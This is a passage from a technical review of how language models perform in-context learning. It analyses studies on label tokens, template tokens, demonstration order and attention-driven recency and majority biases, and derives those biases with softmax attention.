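A model can use the mapping and still do well with random labels. Gao and Gao split the margin into *R*, which follows the demonstrations, and *P*, which follows the meaning of the label words. Random labels support both answers about equally, so *R* should average roughly zero while *P* remains. In Qwen3-4B, *P* alone was about 2.5 nats, so most answers would stay correct. Labels such as "foo" and "bar" provide no *P*, so assigning them randomly should reduce the model to guessing. The small losses that Min and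 colleagues measured therefore don't show that label tokens lack the mapping.

Yang, Cho and Inoue, in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025), looked for attention heads that recognize the label set and heads that learn the mapping from inputs to labels. The heads they linked to the label set attended more to the demonstrations' labels, while those they linked to the mapping attended more to the query. This is consistent with label tokens supplying only the allowed answers but doesn't establish it, because looking up a label by class also requires heads that read the query, and these need not attend to any label token.

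*Task Schema and Binding* (Kim, 2025) similarly distinguishes the kind of answer from the particular answer. Some prompts paired names with sports and others with foods. When Kim copied the output of late feedforward blocks from a food prompt into a sports prompt, the probabilities shifted towards foods in every trial. To change which sport went with a name, Kim copied the whole residual stream near the top of OPT-1.3B, an open model with 24 layers. The answer switched to the source prompt's sport in 62% of trials.

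Kim concludes that separable mechanisms carry information about the kind of answer and the particular answer. However, the residual stream includes the feedforward blocks' outputs, so copying it transfers both. The two patches also act at the final position, after information from the demonstrations has arrived there, so they can't show which tokens that information came from.

Kim also tested all 24 orders of four demonstrations in Llama-2-7B. In runs patched from another sports prompt, the total probability of sports words averaged 98.4% and never fell below 90.7%. Order may matter little for the kind of answer the model gives, although the patch may have supplied the kind of answer. Kim attributes most failures to find the right answer to recency bias, but the evidence is eight cases in which OPT-1.3B gave another demonstration's answer, regardless of that demonstration's position.

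### Hiding the text, the stopwords or the template

In *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared the template with the text directly. They divided each demonstration, apart from its label, into three types of token: template tokens (the fixed wording), stopword tokens (punctuation and function words such as conjunctions) and content tokens (the rest of the text). Each prompt began with an instruction, which for AG News listed the four topics, followed by four demonstrations.

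The researchers let the model process the demonstrations normally, then blocked the query from attending to one type of token. These hidden tokens could still pass information to later tokens in the demonstrations. The table gives the average accuracy on six classification datasets and the change, in percentage points, from hiding each type.

| Model | Nothing hidden | Content | Stopwords | Template |
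|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | 58.0% | −0.9 | −9.9 | −23.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.7% | −3.8 | −2.5 | −32.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.2% | −0.6 | −0.8 | −22.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 73.6% | −1.3 | −2.9 | −33.5 |
| Llama 33B | 81.6% | −1.5 | −4.3 | −32.7 |

Content tokens far outnumber the other two types, yet hiding them reduced performance by less than four points. The query evidently needs little direct access to the demonstrations' text, as one would expect if other tokens already contained the relevant information from it.

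The template looks far more important, but the last column may be misleading. On SST-2 and DBPedia, the published accuracies for all five models match, to the first decimal, those from runs that also hid the stopwords. Visible stopwords should have made a difference. Llama 2 7B scored 78.1% on SST-2 with only labels and stopwords visible, but 61.0% both with the template hidden and with the template and stopwords hidden. The two settings that hid the template may not have differed on these datasets.

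Bai and colleagues tested Gemma 3 4B, a newer model, on three datasets. Its average accuracy was 81.4% with the template hidden and 86.0% with the stopwords hidden, but only 18.0% with both hidden. This suggests that template tokens and stopwords can largely substitute for each other in this model.

The 18.0% includes a score of 1.6% on AG News, where guessing among the four topics would give 25%. The model therefore almost certainly produced something other than a topic name, even though the labels were still visible and the instruction listed them. If it had lost only the mapping from inputs to labels, it would still have named a topic. Template and stopword tokens seem to carry the cue to answer with a label.

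These experiments can't rank the template against the labels, because Bai and colleagues kept the label tokens visible in every run.

#### Deleting words instead of hiding them

To test whether other tokens gather information from the content words, Bai and colleagues compared hiding those words from only the query with deleting them from the prompt, which kept every token from using them. Llama 7B scored 72.8% with the words hidden and 54.9% with them deleted. In three other models, the gap was 5.5 to 12.8 points.

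Bai and colleagues conclude that template and stopword tokens gather information from the content words. But both versions also contained the label tokens, which may have gathered some or all of that information. Deletion also produces strange prompts, with leftover punctuation in place of an article, and this may explain part of the gap.

When Bai and colleagues deleted the template, accuracy fell to 0% in every model. It recovered when they put back only the last template token before the answer. Without that token, nothing indicated that a label should come next, so the 0% accuracy is little evidence about what the template stores.

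The effect of the template's wording varies widely between models. When Bai and colleagues replaced the template words with the same nonsense strings in every demonstration, average accuracy fell from 74.8% to 15.5% in Llama 7B but only from 81.6% to 68.2% in Llama 33B. Llama 13B scored 49.3% when the nonsense strings were the same in every demonstration, but only 24.3% when they changed each time. A result about template tokens may therefore not carry over to another model, even in the same family, or to another template.

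### The token before the label

In the running prompt, the colon after "Sentiment" is a template token that comes after the whole review and just before the label. *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Inoue and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the colon first encodes the review, and the label token then merges this encoding with its own identity. In this account, attention heads at the final position attend to label tokens whose merged states resemble the query's encoding and copy their labels.

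Researchers tested where the model encodes the text in Llama 3 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They found each text's nearest neighbours among the other texts, once using the model's internal states and once using a separate model built to represent sentences, and measured how much the two sets overlapped. In Llama 3 70B, the token before the label gave the best match, while the label token itself matched poorly. The match at the token before the label improved over roughly the first 28 of 80 layers.

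Cho, Inoue and colleagues present the poor match as an important supplement to the anchor hypothesis. But their test measures how well a state captures the overall meaning of a text, which a label token may not need to do. If the label token stores only the class of the review, as Gao and Gao found, its states for two reviews of the same class would be similar even if the reviews were about different films.

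Other measurements support the merging step. Cho, Inoue and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the text's class from the token before the label, then applied it to the label token. In the middle layers the classifier still worked well, even when they replaced the label with a wrong one, so the label token held the text's class as well as its own identity. But the two interacted, as the classifier did better on correct labels than on wrong ones. This would happen if a matching label strengthened the class signal and a wrong one weakened it.

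#### Cutting each step

The researchers then cut the attention connections for each step in every layer of Llama 3 8B. With four demonstrations and nothing cut, the model's accuracy was 68.55%. For comparison, they also cut the same number of randomly chosen connections.

| Connection cut | Change in accuracy | Random cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration text to the token before its label | −30.6 | −1.6 |
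| Query text to the final position | −28.4 | −0.6 |
| Token before the label to the label token | −3.4 | −0.2 |
| Label tokens to the final position | −10.2 | −0.1 |

Removing all the demonstrations lowered accuracy by 17.9 points. All four cuts lowered accuracy more than the random cuts did, so the connections matter, but two results don't fit a single chain of steps.

Cutting the link from the colon to the label token hurt performance only a third as much as cutting the label tokens off from the final position. If the class of a review reached the label token only through the colon, the two cuts should hurt about equally. The label token can also attend to the review directly, as the writer heads in Qwen do, and this may be enough for it to get the class.

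With the label tokens cut off from the final position, the model kept 7.7 of the 17.9 points that the demonstrations had added. If only the label tokens carried the task, the whole gain should have disappeared. Some of the remaining gain may come from the answer format, which the template can supply. Label information could also reach the final position indirectly, since the line break after a label can attend to it and pass the result on.

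Cho, Inoue and colleagues identify another possible indirect route. The colon before the fourth label comes after three complete demonstrations, so the model may already have retrieved a label there. Later colons, including the one at the final position, can copy that result. Cutting the links between these tokens lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, so this route alone probably contributes little, though others may have compensated for its loss. They leave a full list of such routes to future work. They also did not expect the link from the text to the colon to matter so much in the later layers, and suggest that other mechanisms run in parallel.

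The final position may not need label tokens to determine the query's class. In Llama 3 70B, a simple classifier applied to an intermediate state at layer 34 reached 84.3% accuracy, while the model's own answers were 66.2% accurate. Cho, Inoue and colleagues infer that the earlier layers classify the input and the later ones turn the result into a label. On this view, label tokens are needed mainly to connect the already identified class to the prompt's word for it.

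### Copying label tokens into another prompt

To test whether the label tokens hold enough information to do the task, Zheng and colleagues copied the tokens' states into a prompt with random answers. This test is more direct than cutting connections, which shows only what the model depends on. They tried string length and other arbitrary rules, all of which required LLaMA-7B to get the mapping from the prompt.

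They compared this with copying the state at the final position, averaged over several prompts. Earlier work had suggested that this one state could hold the whole task. Guessing would give 50% in every row.

| Task | Normal prompt | Label tokens copied | Final position copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| String length, only "a" and "b" | 78% | 66% | 61% |
| String length, all letters | 72% | 63% | 56% |
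| Digit of 5 or more | 64% | 60% | 62% |
| Comparing two numbers, 8 demonstrations | 57% | 53% | 51% |
| Comparing two numbers, 16 demonstrations | 71% | 61% | 56% |

Patching in only the label tokens from the normal prompt's demonstrations restored between 43% and 71% of the accuracy above chance. This was more than patching the final position restored on every task except the one with digits. The missing accuracy may depend on other tokens, or the patch may not have restored everything that the label tokens normally contribute.

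The results were different for naming capital cities, which LLaMA-7B already knew how to do. Copying the state at the final position into a prompt without demonstrations worked as well as giving the model real ones, if the state came from a prompt with at least three demonstrations. Copying the states at the label tokens also helped, but worked best in earlier layers. This would fit the model moving task information from the label tokens to the final position partway through the network. For a familiar task, the model may only need to identify the task at the final position, whereas an arbitrary rule requires information from several demonstrations.

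Zheng and colleagues also removed the information about string length from the label tokens' states. This lowered accuracy sharply in early layers but made little difference at layer 13, which is in the range where copying the states worked. At that layer, the label tokens seem to hold something more abstract than the length itself, perhaps whether the string counts as long or short. That would be enough for the task and would match the class signal that Gao and Gao found.

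### What remains of the anchor claim

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from using accuracy to measure what a token stores. Hiding a token can leave accuracy almost unchanged if another token holds the same information, as Gemma 3's template and stopwords seem to. Cutting connections between tokens can also lower accuracy by more than the lost information explains. When Cho, Inoue and colleagues cut the demonstrations' text off from the token before each label, accuracy fell 12.7 points below what the model achieved without any demonstrations. Missing information alone can't explain that, so the damaged demonstrations must have made the model's predictions worse. Copying states from a working prompt is less likely to do this, so the patching results are better evidence of what label tokens hold.

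The choice of labels also matters. With arbitrary labels, the prompt is the only source of the mapping, and Gao and Gao traced most of the effect of swapping such labels in Qwen to the label tokens' values. With meaningful labels, a model can do well on *P* alone, once it has recognised which answers the prompt allows. So the accuracy that Llama 3 8B kept without a direct link from the label tokens is weak evidence that the mapping took another route. Cutting the same link with labels such as "foo" and "bar" would show how much of the mapping takes another route.

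Tokens other than the labels also store information from the demonstrations. The token before the label encodes the text more fully than the label token does, and template words and stopwords help the model recognise that it should answer with a label. Label tokens are still a main place where the model links a demonstration's label to the class of its text, and later layers get much of this mapping from them. The evidence for this is strongest for arbitrary labels and simple rules.

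Demonstration order could affect the answer without acting through the label tokens. The colon before a label and the line break after it can both attend to earlier demonstrations, and the final position can attend to both. If an experiment changed the order while holding only the label tokens' states fixed, the order could still affect the answer through these other tokens.

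## How order changes what each label token holds

Let A, B, C and D stand for four demonstrations, and compare a prompt that presents them as A B C D with one that presents them as A B D C. Because of the causal mask, every internal state in A and B is exactly the same in both prompts. Each token there starts with the same embedding at the same position. In the first layer it draws only on itself and earlier tokens, which also match, so its state after that layer matches too. The same reasoning applies to every later layer. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, write this rule as

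$$h_t = f_\theta(x_{1:t})$$

where *h* is the state at position *t* and *x* with its subscript is the text up to and including that position. C, D and the query have different text before them in the two prompts, so their states can differ.

| | Comes after, in A B C D | Comes after, in A B D C | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | nothing | identical |
| B | A | A | identical |
| C | A, B | A, B, D | can differ |
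| D | A, B, C | A, B | can differ |
| Query | A, B, C, D | A, B, D, C | can differ |

C also starts later by the length of D, and D starts earlier by the length of C. The query stays at the same position because the total length doesn't change.

Across all 24 orders, one demonstration's label token can have at most 16 different states: one if the demonstration comes first, three if it comes second, and six each if it comes third or fourth. A swap near the start of the prompt can change more states than a swap near the end. For example, exchanging A and B can change every state after the opening template words.

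Reordering the demonstrations can change a label token's state without affecting the answer. In Qwen3-4B, early heads mark a label token if the same label has already appeared. The label token for "Beautiful film" gets no mark when that review is the first positive one in the running prompt, but it gets a mark when "The greatest musicians" comes before it. The label pattern is PPNN in both cases. However, Gao and Gao found that the heads that pass these marks to the final position attend about evenly to all the label tokens. Any order of this prompt has two marked label tokens, so the total signal should barely change.

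### Three routes from order to answer

Changing the order of the demonstrations can change what each label token holds, because different text comes before it. It can also change how much attention the label token receives, because its distance from the final position changes. The encoding of the query can change too, because the query's words, such as "Amazing", also attend to the demonstrations.

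With rotary position embedding, the query's encoding, the label token's contents and the distance between the label token and the final position all affect the score that a head at the final position gives to the label token. The encoding affects the head's query vector, the contents affect the label token's key, and the distance determines the rotation. The contents also affect the label token's value vector, and therefore what the head copies. If attention shifts towards late labels after a reordering, any of the three could be the cause, and the attention weights alone can't show which.

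Gao and Gao attribute the order effects in their tests to reader heads, which attend more to later label tokens. But a later label token also has more text before it, which can affect its key vector, so part of that preference could come from the key rather than the token's position.

### Links between demonstrations in Gemma-2

Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, tested whether a model needs demonstrations to influence one another. They mainly studied Gemma-2 2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters, on five tasks: copying a word, capitalising it, putting a verb in the past tense, naming a country's capital and naming an athlete's sport. Each demonstration was an input and an output separated by a tab and followed by a line break. In the capitals task, for example, the input "Moldova" was paired with the output "Chisinau". The outputs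 take the place of label tokens, although most appear only once in a prompt.

The method is a form of ablation that cuts links between positions. To cut the link from "Moldova" to "Chisinau", the researchers ran a second prompt with random words in place of all the inputs and outputs. When the heads at "Chisinau" attended to "Moldova", they received the random word's keys and values, in every layer and head at once. All other positions still received the real ones. The random prompt kept the tabs and line breaks, so a cut link could still convey the prompt's format but not its words.

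They then cut every link except those in a small circuit where no demonstration can affect another. Each output can draw on its own input, and the final position can draw on the outputs and the query. If the model needed only this circuit, reordering the demonstrations could change the outputs' contents only through their positions.

The table gives the accuracy of Gemma-2 2B with ten demonstrations. The last column is for the circuit the researchers chose for each task. Every circuit except the one for copying includes links between demonstrations.

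| Task | Full model | Independent demonstrations | Chosen circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Athlete's sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |
| Capitalising | 99% | 55% | 97% |
| Country's capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |

The independent circuit kept at least 85% of the full model's accuracy on three tasks but less than 60% on the other two. The chosen circuits kept at least 90% on all five. For capitalising, the researchers added links from each output to all later outputs. For the other three tasks, links from each input to the next input and from each output to the next output were enough.

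The evidence for these links is strong only on the capitalising and capitals tasks. Each accuracy was measured on 100 test prompts, so the gains of one point on past tense and seven on sports could be due to chance.

Model size also matters. In the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2, the independent circuit reached only 16% and 34% on capitalising, but 78% and 80% on capitals, not far below the full models' 90% and 89%. The smaller model's heavy dependence on these links for capitals was therefore not typical of the family.

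Most links between demonstrations were in the lower half of the network, while links from outputs to the final position were mainly in the middle and upper layers. This matches the sequence of steps in the anchor hypothesis but adds contextualisation, in which earlier demonstrations shape the states of later ones before information from those states passes to the final position.

#### What the links carry

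To find out what information these links carried, Bakalova and colleagues replaced it with information from altered prompts. On the capitals task, they changed what each output received from the previous one. Supplying another country's capital did no significant harm, but a random word lowered accuracy. The link seems to carry the fact that the outputs are capitals, rather than which capital came before.

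The links between inputs gave a similar result. With three demonstrations, the circuit's accuracy was 79%. When the researchers changed the information that reached the query from earlier countries, accuracy fell to 58% using random words but was 80% using other countries. When they instead changed the information that reached the outputs, accuracy was 70% using random words and 78% using other countries. The drop to 58% is direct evidence that earlier demonstrations affect the query's encoding.

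In the capitalisation task, the links between outputs also carried some information about the task itself, at least with three demonstrations. Accuracy was 89% with the links intact, 81% when they carried capitalised words that didn't match their inputs, and 56% when they carried random lowercase words.

These findings suggest that contextualisation may do little to make such tasks sensitive to order. If a link conveys only that the inputs are countries, any earlier country can supply that information. Replacing the earlier demonstrations with other valid ones had no discernible effect on accuracy, and the predecessors are still valid after a reordering. However, reordering can change a demonstration's number of predecessors, since the first has none and the last has the most. The margins can also change while accuracy stays the same.

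Classification might be more sensitive to order because neighbouring demonstrations can belong to different classes. For example, a negative review can come first or follow two positive ones, and the links between demonstrations might carry that difference. Bakalova and colleagues didn't test sentiment or topic classification.

#### When some demonstrations are ambiguous

Contextualisation mattered more when the demonstrations left the task unclear. "Put" is its own past tense, so a demonstration that pairs "put" with "put" fits both the past-tense task and copying. Bakalova and colleagues built prompts of ten demonstrations, with seven ambiguous verbs at random positions. The full model answered 95% of queries correctly. The independent circuit answered only 56% correctly, down from 93% on ordinary past-tense prompts, and most of its errors were copies of the query.

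Adding links between neighbouring inputs and neighbouring outputs raised accuracy to 68%. To reach 90%, the researchers needed a larger set of links, including some through the tabs between inputs and outputs. These tabs had hardly mattered on the ordinary tasks.

They then asked whether the extra links carried information about the past-tense task from the three clear demonstrations to the ambiguous ones, or changed the clear demonstrations in response to the ambiguous ones. To find out, they took the output states that the final position read and replaced them with states from prompts whose demonstrations were all ambiguous or all clear.

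| Output states replaced | With states from an all-ambiguous prompt | With states from an all-clear prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The seven ambiguous demonstrations | 90% | 94% |
| The three clear demonstrations | 2% | 46% |

Accuracy without any replacement was 90%. The drop to 2% is unsurprising, because that replacement removed the only clear evidence for the past-tense task. The drop to 46% is more informative, because the replacement states came from a prompt entirely about the past tense, yet they worked much worse than the originals. The output of a clear demonstration therefore holds something that depends on the ambiguous demonstrations in the prompt, and the model needs it to avoid copying.

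The causal mask allows only earlier ambiguous demonstrations to have this effect. A clear demonstration can be affected by all seven ambiguous ones if it comes last, but by none if it comes first. So moving the three clear demonstrations to the front should lower accuracy, unless another route compensates. Bakalova and colleagues placed the ambiguous verbs at random and reported average accuracy, so this prediction is still untested.

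The experiments show that order could affect the answer through the contents of the outputs and the encoding of the query. They did not measure reordering itself, so the results can't show how much of any order effect occurs in these two ways.

### Parallel evidence from multiple-choice prompts

Ok and Lee measured the effect of changing the order, but they moved whole parts of a prompt instead of demonstrations. Their prompts contained a passage, a question about it and four answer options. The options' states can include information from the passage only if it comes before them, but the final position can attend to both the passage and the options in either order.

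Across 21 models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and four reading datasets, accuracy averaged 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with the passage last. Accuracy with the passage last was about the same as with no passage at all. The unfamiliar format is unlikely to explain the gap, because instruction tuning barely changed it and five demonstrations of the passage-last format raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. Forgetting the options doesn't explain it either, because the models could repeat them slightly more accurately with the passage last. In Flan-T5 models, which process the prompt without a causal mask, the gap was only 2.3 points.

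Ok and Lee then intervened on the options' states. In prompts with the passage first, they blocked attention from the options to the passage, and accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%. In prompts with the passage last, they replaced the options' states in the middle and later layers with those from the passage-first prompt. This raised accuracy from 54.5% to 60.5%, closing about 40% of the gap between the two orders.

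The patch gives a better estimate than blocking attention of how much the options' contents matter. Blocking attention reduced accuracy to 12 points below that of the passage-last prompts. The options can't use information from the passage in those prompts either, so the block must also have disrupted the model in some other way. Repeating the options after the passage, which doesn't require intervening inside the model, raised accuracy to 62.8%.

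The size of this gap doesn't apply to demonstrations, because an option is hard to judge without the passage, whereas each demonstration contains both its input and its label. In every order, a label token comes after its own review, so its state can encode that review's class. The multiple-choice results still support the mechanism, because changing what came before the options changed their states, and restoring those states improved the answers.

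### Clusters at the final position

Any effect of demonstration order on the answer must appear in the state at the final position, because the model computes its answer from that state. Pham, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Selection and Ordering of In-Context Demonstrations via Prompt Embedding Clustering*, compared these states across all 120 orders of five demonstrations, keeping the query fixed. They tested open models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on tasks ranging from sentiment classification to reversing a string of letters.

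Orders with the same first demonstration tended to have similar final states. Orders with the same last demonstration did too, but the similarity was usually weaker. To check this in the full space rather than only in two-dimensional plots, Pham and colleagues clustered the 120 states into 20 groups, the number of possible pairs of first and last demonstrations. For each position in each cluster, they found the most common demonstration and the share of orders that had it there. This share was highest at the first position, lower in the middle and higher again at the last.

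They also measured how much a small change in each input token would alter the final state. Tokens near either end of the prompt had more influence than those in the middle, and those at the beginning had the most. The difference between the beginning and the end shrank as the number of demonstrations grew.

To look for the cause, Pham and colleagues trained small 12-layer transformers on Wikipedia text, with and without the causal mask and position signals, and measured token influence on sequences of random words. Early tokens had unusually high influence only in models with the mask. Without the mask, late tokens had high influence in models with fixed sine-wave position signals, but not in models with rotary or learned ones. The influence of late tokens therefore seems to depend on how the mask and the position signals interact.

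Removing the mask may also have changed what these models learned. If training scored the prediction at every position, as is usual, a model without the mask could copy the next token from its input instead of predicting it. The random words contain no demonstrations or labels, so the experiment is evidence about the influence of position in general, not about label tokens.

#### A theorem about the first token

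Pham and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason why the first demonstration might matter so much. They describe each token's state as a point on a sphere that moves as depth *t* increases:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = P_{x_i}\left(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} V x_j\right)$$

Here *a* is the attention weight, *V* is the value matrix, and *P* keeps the point on the sphere. By the paper's Proposition 4.1, if two prompts have the same first token, all the tokens in both prompts converge to the same point as depth goes to infinity.

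The proof uses an earlier result from *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023), which implies that all the tokens in a prompt converge exponentially fast to a single point. Under the causal mask, the first token attends only to itself, so it follows the same path in both prompts. Since the other tokens in each prompt converge to the same point as the first, both prompts have the same limit.

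The assumptions are far from a real model. *V* must be the identity matrix, so attention averages the states without transforming them. All the starting states must lie in one hemisphere. The equation has no feedforward blocks and no position signals, and the conclusion holds only at infinite depth.

*Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet, 2024) proved a stronger version for masked attention that doesn't need the hemisphere assumption. When *V* is the identity, the first token doesn't move, because it attends only to itself and the value it receives is its own state. For almost all starting states, every other token converges to the first token's state, whatever the query and key matrices are.

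All 24 orders of the running prompt begin with "Review", so the proposition gives them all the same limit and can't distinguish between them. The same applies if the tokeniser puts a start marker before every prompt. According to Gao and Gao, Llama 3.2's tokeniser does this, but Qwen3's and SmolLM3's don't. Pham and colleagues note that their result still holds when a prompt opens with an instruction, but it then predicts a single cluster containing every order, not separate clusters for different first demonstrations.

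At the limit, every token would hold the first token's starting state, so the final position would hold the same state for every query and the model would always give the same answer. A model that can do the task must therefore be far from this limit, and the proposition gives no lower bound on how much the states under two orders still differ before they reach it.

Karagodin and colleagues conjectured that when the value matrix *V* has distinct positive eigenvalues, the tokens gather at two opposite points whose positions are determined by *V*, not by the first token. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) proved part of this for symmetric matrices. Even when *V* was the identity, Karagodin and colleagues rarely saw a full collapse in simulations. In one example, 200 tokens formed seven clusters that barely moved for a long time.

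Later theory fits the observed pattern better. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that the mask increasingly favours early positions as depth grows, while relative position signals partly offset this. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026), Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues also account for how each layer adds its output to the existing state. In their model, the two ends of the prompt often have the most influence at finite depth, as Pham and colleagues observed. At infinite depth, a collapse is no longer inevitable.

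The prefix argument is a simpler explanation for the stronger clustering by first demonstration, and it also applies when every prompt opens with the same token. Two orders with the same first demonstration have identical states throughout it, but if they share only the last demonstration, the text before it differs, so its states can differ too. This might explain the asymmetry, but it doesn't show how strongly the shared states influence the final position.

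The attention sink could contribute in models without a start marker, where the first word of the first demonstration serves as the sink. In Qwen2.5-72B, Pham and colleagues found that the final position gave 80% to 90% of its attention to the first token throughout the first 40 of 80 layers, which they took as support for the proposition. But heavy attention to a sink may not affect the output much. Gao and Gao set the value of Qwen3-4B's first token to zero in the layers where the readers operate. On prompts with repeated labels, the margin changed by 0.03 nats, too little to distinguish from zero.

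#### Clustering by the first demonstration and recency bias

Strong clustering by the first demonstration is compatible with recency bias, which favours the labels of the last demonstrations. Clustering depends on the whole state at the final position, while the choice between two labels depends only on the direction in that state that raises one label's score relative to the other's.

Suppose that changing the first demonstration moves the final state by 10 units in a direction that doesn't affect the label scores. Changing the last label moves it by only one unit, but along the direction that determines the answer, from 0.5 on the "Positive" side to 0.5 on the "Negative" side. Prompts with the same first demonstration are at most one unit apart, and prompts with different first demonstrations are at least 10 units apart, so the states cluster by first demonstration even though the last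 label decides every answer.

The measurements of token influence have the same limitation, since they count changes in all directions equally. Pham and colleagues argue that the clusters explain why answers vary with order, but for a two-label task they would need to show that the clusters also differ along the direction that separates the labels.

Pham and colleagues' search method doesn't settle this either. It tries each available demonstration in first place, fills the other places at random and keeps the prompt that gives the most confident prediction. With six demonstrations available and four in each prompt, it compares six prompts instead of all 360. Qwen2.5-14B's average accuracy was 89.6% with this method, compared with 88.3% for the full search and 85.0% for a single random prompt. They did not report a comparison with six random prompts, so the improvement over a single prompt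 could come from choosing among several, whether or not they begin with different demonstrations.

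## How attention to label tokens produces recency and majority bias

An order favours the last label only if it moves the final state along the direction that separates the labels. Attention can do this even if each label token holds the same content in every order. A head at the final position divides its attention among tokens with a softmax, which can produce both majority label bias and recency bias, which Zhao and colleagues measured in GPT-3. A label that appears more often has more tokens to receive attention. If the position signal also raises the scores of later tokens, labels near the end of the prompt receive more attention than earlier ones.

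### Deriving the two biases

Number the label tokens 0, 1, 2 and so on from the start of the prompt. Suppose that a head gives a label token a score that is *L* higher if its demonstration belongs to the query's class, and *g* higher for each place further along. For a positive query, the total attention to "Positive" tokens (*A*<sub>P</sub>) compares with the total for "Negative" tokens (*A*<sub>N</sub>) as follows:

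$$\log \frac{A_P}{A_N} = L + \log \frac{\sum_{k \in P} e^{gk}}{\sum_{k \in N} e^{gk}}$$

For a negative query, *L* has a minus sign. The attention sink and all other tokens cancel out of the ratio.

The second term contains both biases. If position has no effect (*g* = 0), the term is the logarithm of the ratio of label counts. Three positive demonstrations and one negative, in any order, then give a push of ln 3, or 1.1 nats, towards "Positive". If the counts are equal and *g* is above zero, the term depends only on the label pattern and favours later labels. The term does not depend on the query in either case, so it is the kind of shift in the dividing line that Zhao and colleagues could correct.

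Suppose four label tokens match the query equally well and each place adds 0.2 nats. Their relative weights are 1, 1.22, 1.49 and 1.82. The table shows how attention to label tokens divides under each of the six patterns.

| Label pattern | "Positive" | "Negative" |
|---|---|---|
| PPNN | 40% | 60% |
| PNPN | 45% | 55% |
| NPPN | 49% | 51% |
| PNNP | 51% | 49% |
| NPNP | 55% | 45% |
| NNPP | 60% | 40% |

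Reversing the order of the demonstrations exactly reverses the preference. Under PPNN, each "Negative" token comes two places after a "Positive" one, so recency favors "Negative" by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 nats. On a positive query, the head will attend more to "Positive" only if the match with the query adds more than 0.4 nats to that label's score.

Under PPPN, the two biases oppose each other. With 0.2 nats per place, the single "Negative" token gets 33% of the attention to labels, which is more than its 25% share of the tokens but far from a majority. For the last label to outweigh the other three, the gain has to satisfy

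$$e^{3g} > 1 + e^{g} + e^{2g}$$

This requires a position effect of more than about 0.61 nats per place, or 1.83 nats from the first label token to the last, which would give the last token over six times as much attention as the first. GPT-3 2.7B answered "Negative" on nearly 90% of queries after a PPPN prompt, so if attention to label tokens were the only cause, the position effect would have to be at least this strong.

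As demonstrations are added, the increase in attention score per place needed for the last label to outweigh all earlier ones combined rises only slightly. An increase of ln 2 (about 0.69 nats) per place is enough for any number of earlier labels. However, the total difference needed between the first and last scores keeps growing. For the last label to outweigh seven earlier ones, its token's score must be about 4.8 nats above the first's.

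### What the derivation assumes

The example assumes that all the label tokens match the query equally well. In a real prompt, "Beautiful film" may match the query better than "The greatest musicians", and swapping the two would then change the total attention to "Positive". But moving the better match one place later only multiplies its weight by *e*<sup>*g*</sup>, so swapping two neighbours with the same label can shift the log-ratio by at most *g*, here 0.2 nats. A larger effect would have to come from something else, such as a change in what the label tokens contain.

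A steady gain per place is realistic for only some models. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* analyses a decay mask, modelled on a method called ALiBi, that lowers each score by a fixed amount for every token of distance. A penalty of 0.01 nats per token and demonstrations of 20 tokens would give the 0.2 nats per place used in the example, and longer demonstrations would give larger steps.

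Rotary position embedding does not guarantee that attention scores fall with distance. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) proves that for any query vector and any distance, some key vector gets its highest score at exactly that distance. With random Gaussian queries and keys, the expected score does not fall with distance. So if a head in a rotary model prefers recent labels, it must have learned queries and keys that produce this preference, and other heads may lack it.

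Like anchor re-weighting, the derivation treats attention to a label token as a vote for that label. It therefore assumes that heads copy both labels equally strongly and that later layers don't change the result. Neither assumption always holds in trained models.

### Twelve heads in Llama-7B and GPT-J

Yu and Ananiadou tested a softmax explanation of both biases. They used "foo" and "bar" as labels on five classification datasets, including SST-2 and AG News. Each prompt had two demonstrations of one class, then two of the other, then a query from the same class as the last two, so recency bias favoured the correct answer.

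In each model they identified twelve "in-context heads", six that promote "foo" and six that promote "bar". They found these heads by setting heads in the deep layers to zero one at a time, and by measuring how much each head's output raised the probability of the predicted label. Each of the twelve ranked in the top ten for its label on both tests. Removing the six heads for the correct label caused the average drop in accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4% mentioned earlier, but the size of the drop varied. When "foo" was the correct label, Llama-7B's accuracy fell from 86% to almost zero, while GPT-J's fell from 94% to 51% when "bar" was correct.

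Label tokens supplied 99.1% of these heads' combined effect on the choice between the two labels, so they are the right place to look for bias. But the tokens that received more attention did not always have more influence. When "foo" was correct, Llama's "bar" heads gave 37% of their attention to "foo" tokens and 20% to "bar" tokens. They still promoted "bar", because the values they copied from "bar" tokens strongly favoured that label and those from "foo" tokens hardly favoured either, so the assumption of equal copying is wrong for these heads.

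#### Imbalanced prompts

To test the explanation of majority label bias, Yu and Ananiadou removed the last "foo" demonstration, leaving two for "bar" and one for "foo". In both models, the "foo" heads then gave less total attention to "foo" tokens, and the "bar" heads gave more to "bar" tokens.

This agrees with the derivation, but the outcome was almost certain in advance. If a token is removed from a softmax and the remaining scores stay the same, the total attention to its label must fall and every other token's share must rise. The result shows that nothing in the model compensated for the missing demonstration, but not how much of the bias in the answers comes from attention.

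They also tried to reduce the bias by amplifying what the heads copied from whichever label had fewer demonstrations. Removing a demonstration then changed accuracy by 29.1% less in Llama and 14.9% less in GPT-J. Strengthening the rarer label would help no matter what had weakened it, so this result doesn't identify the cause either.

#### Reversed prompts and the position term

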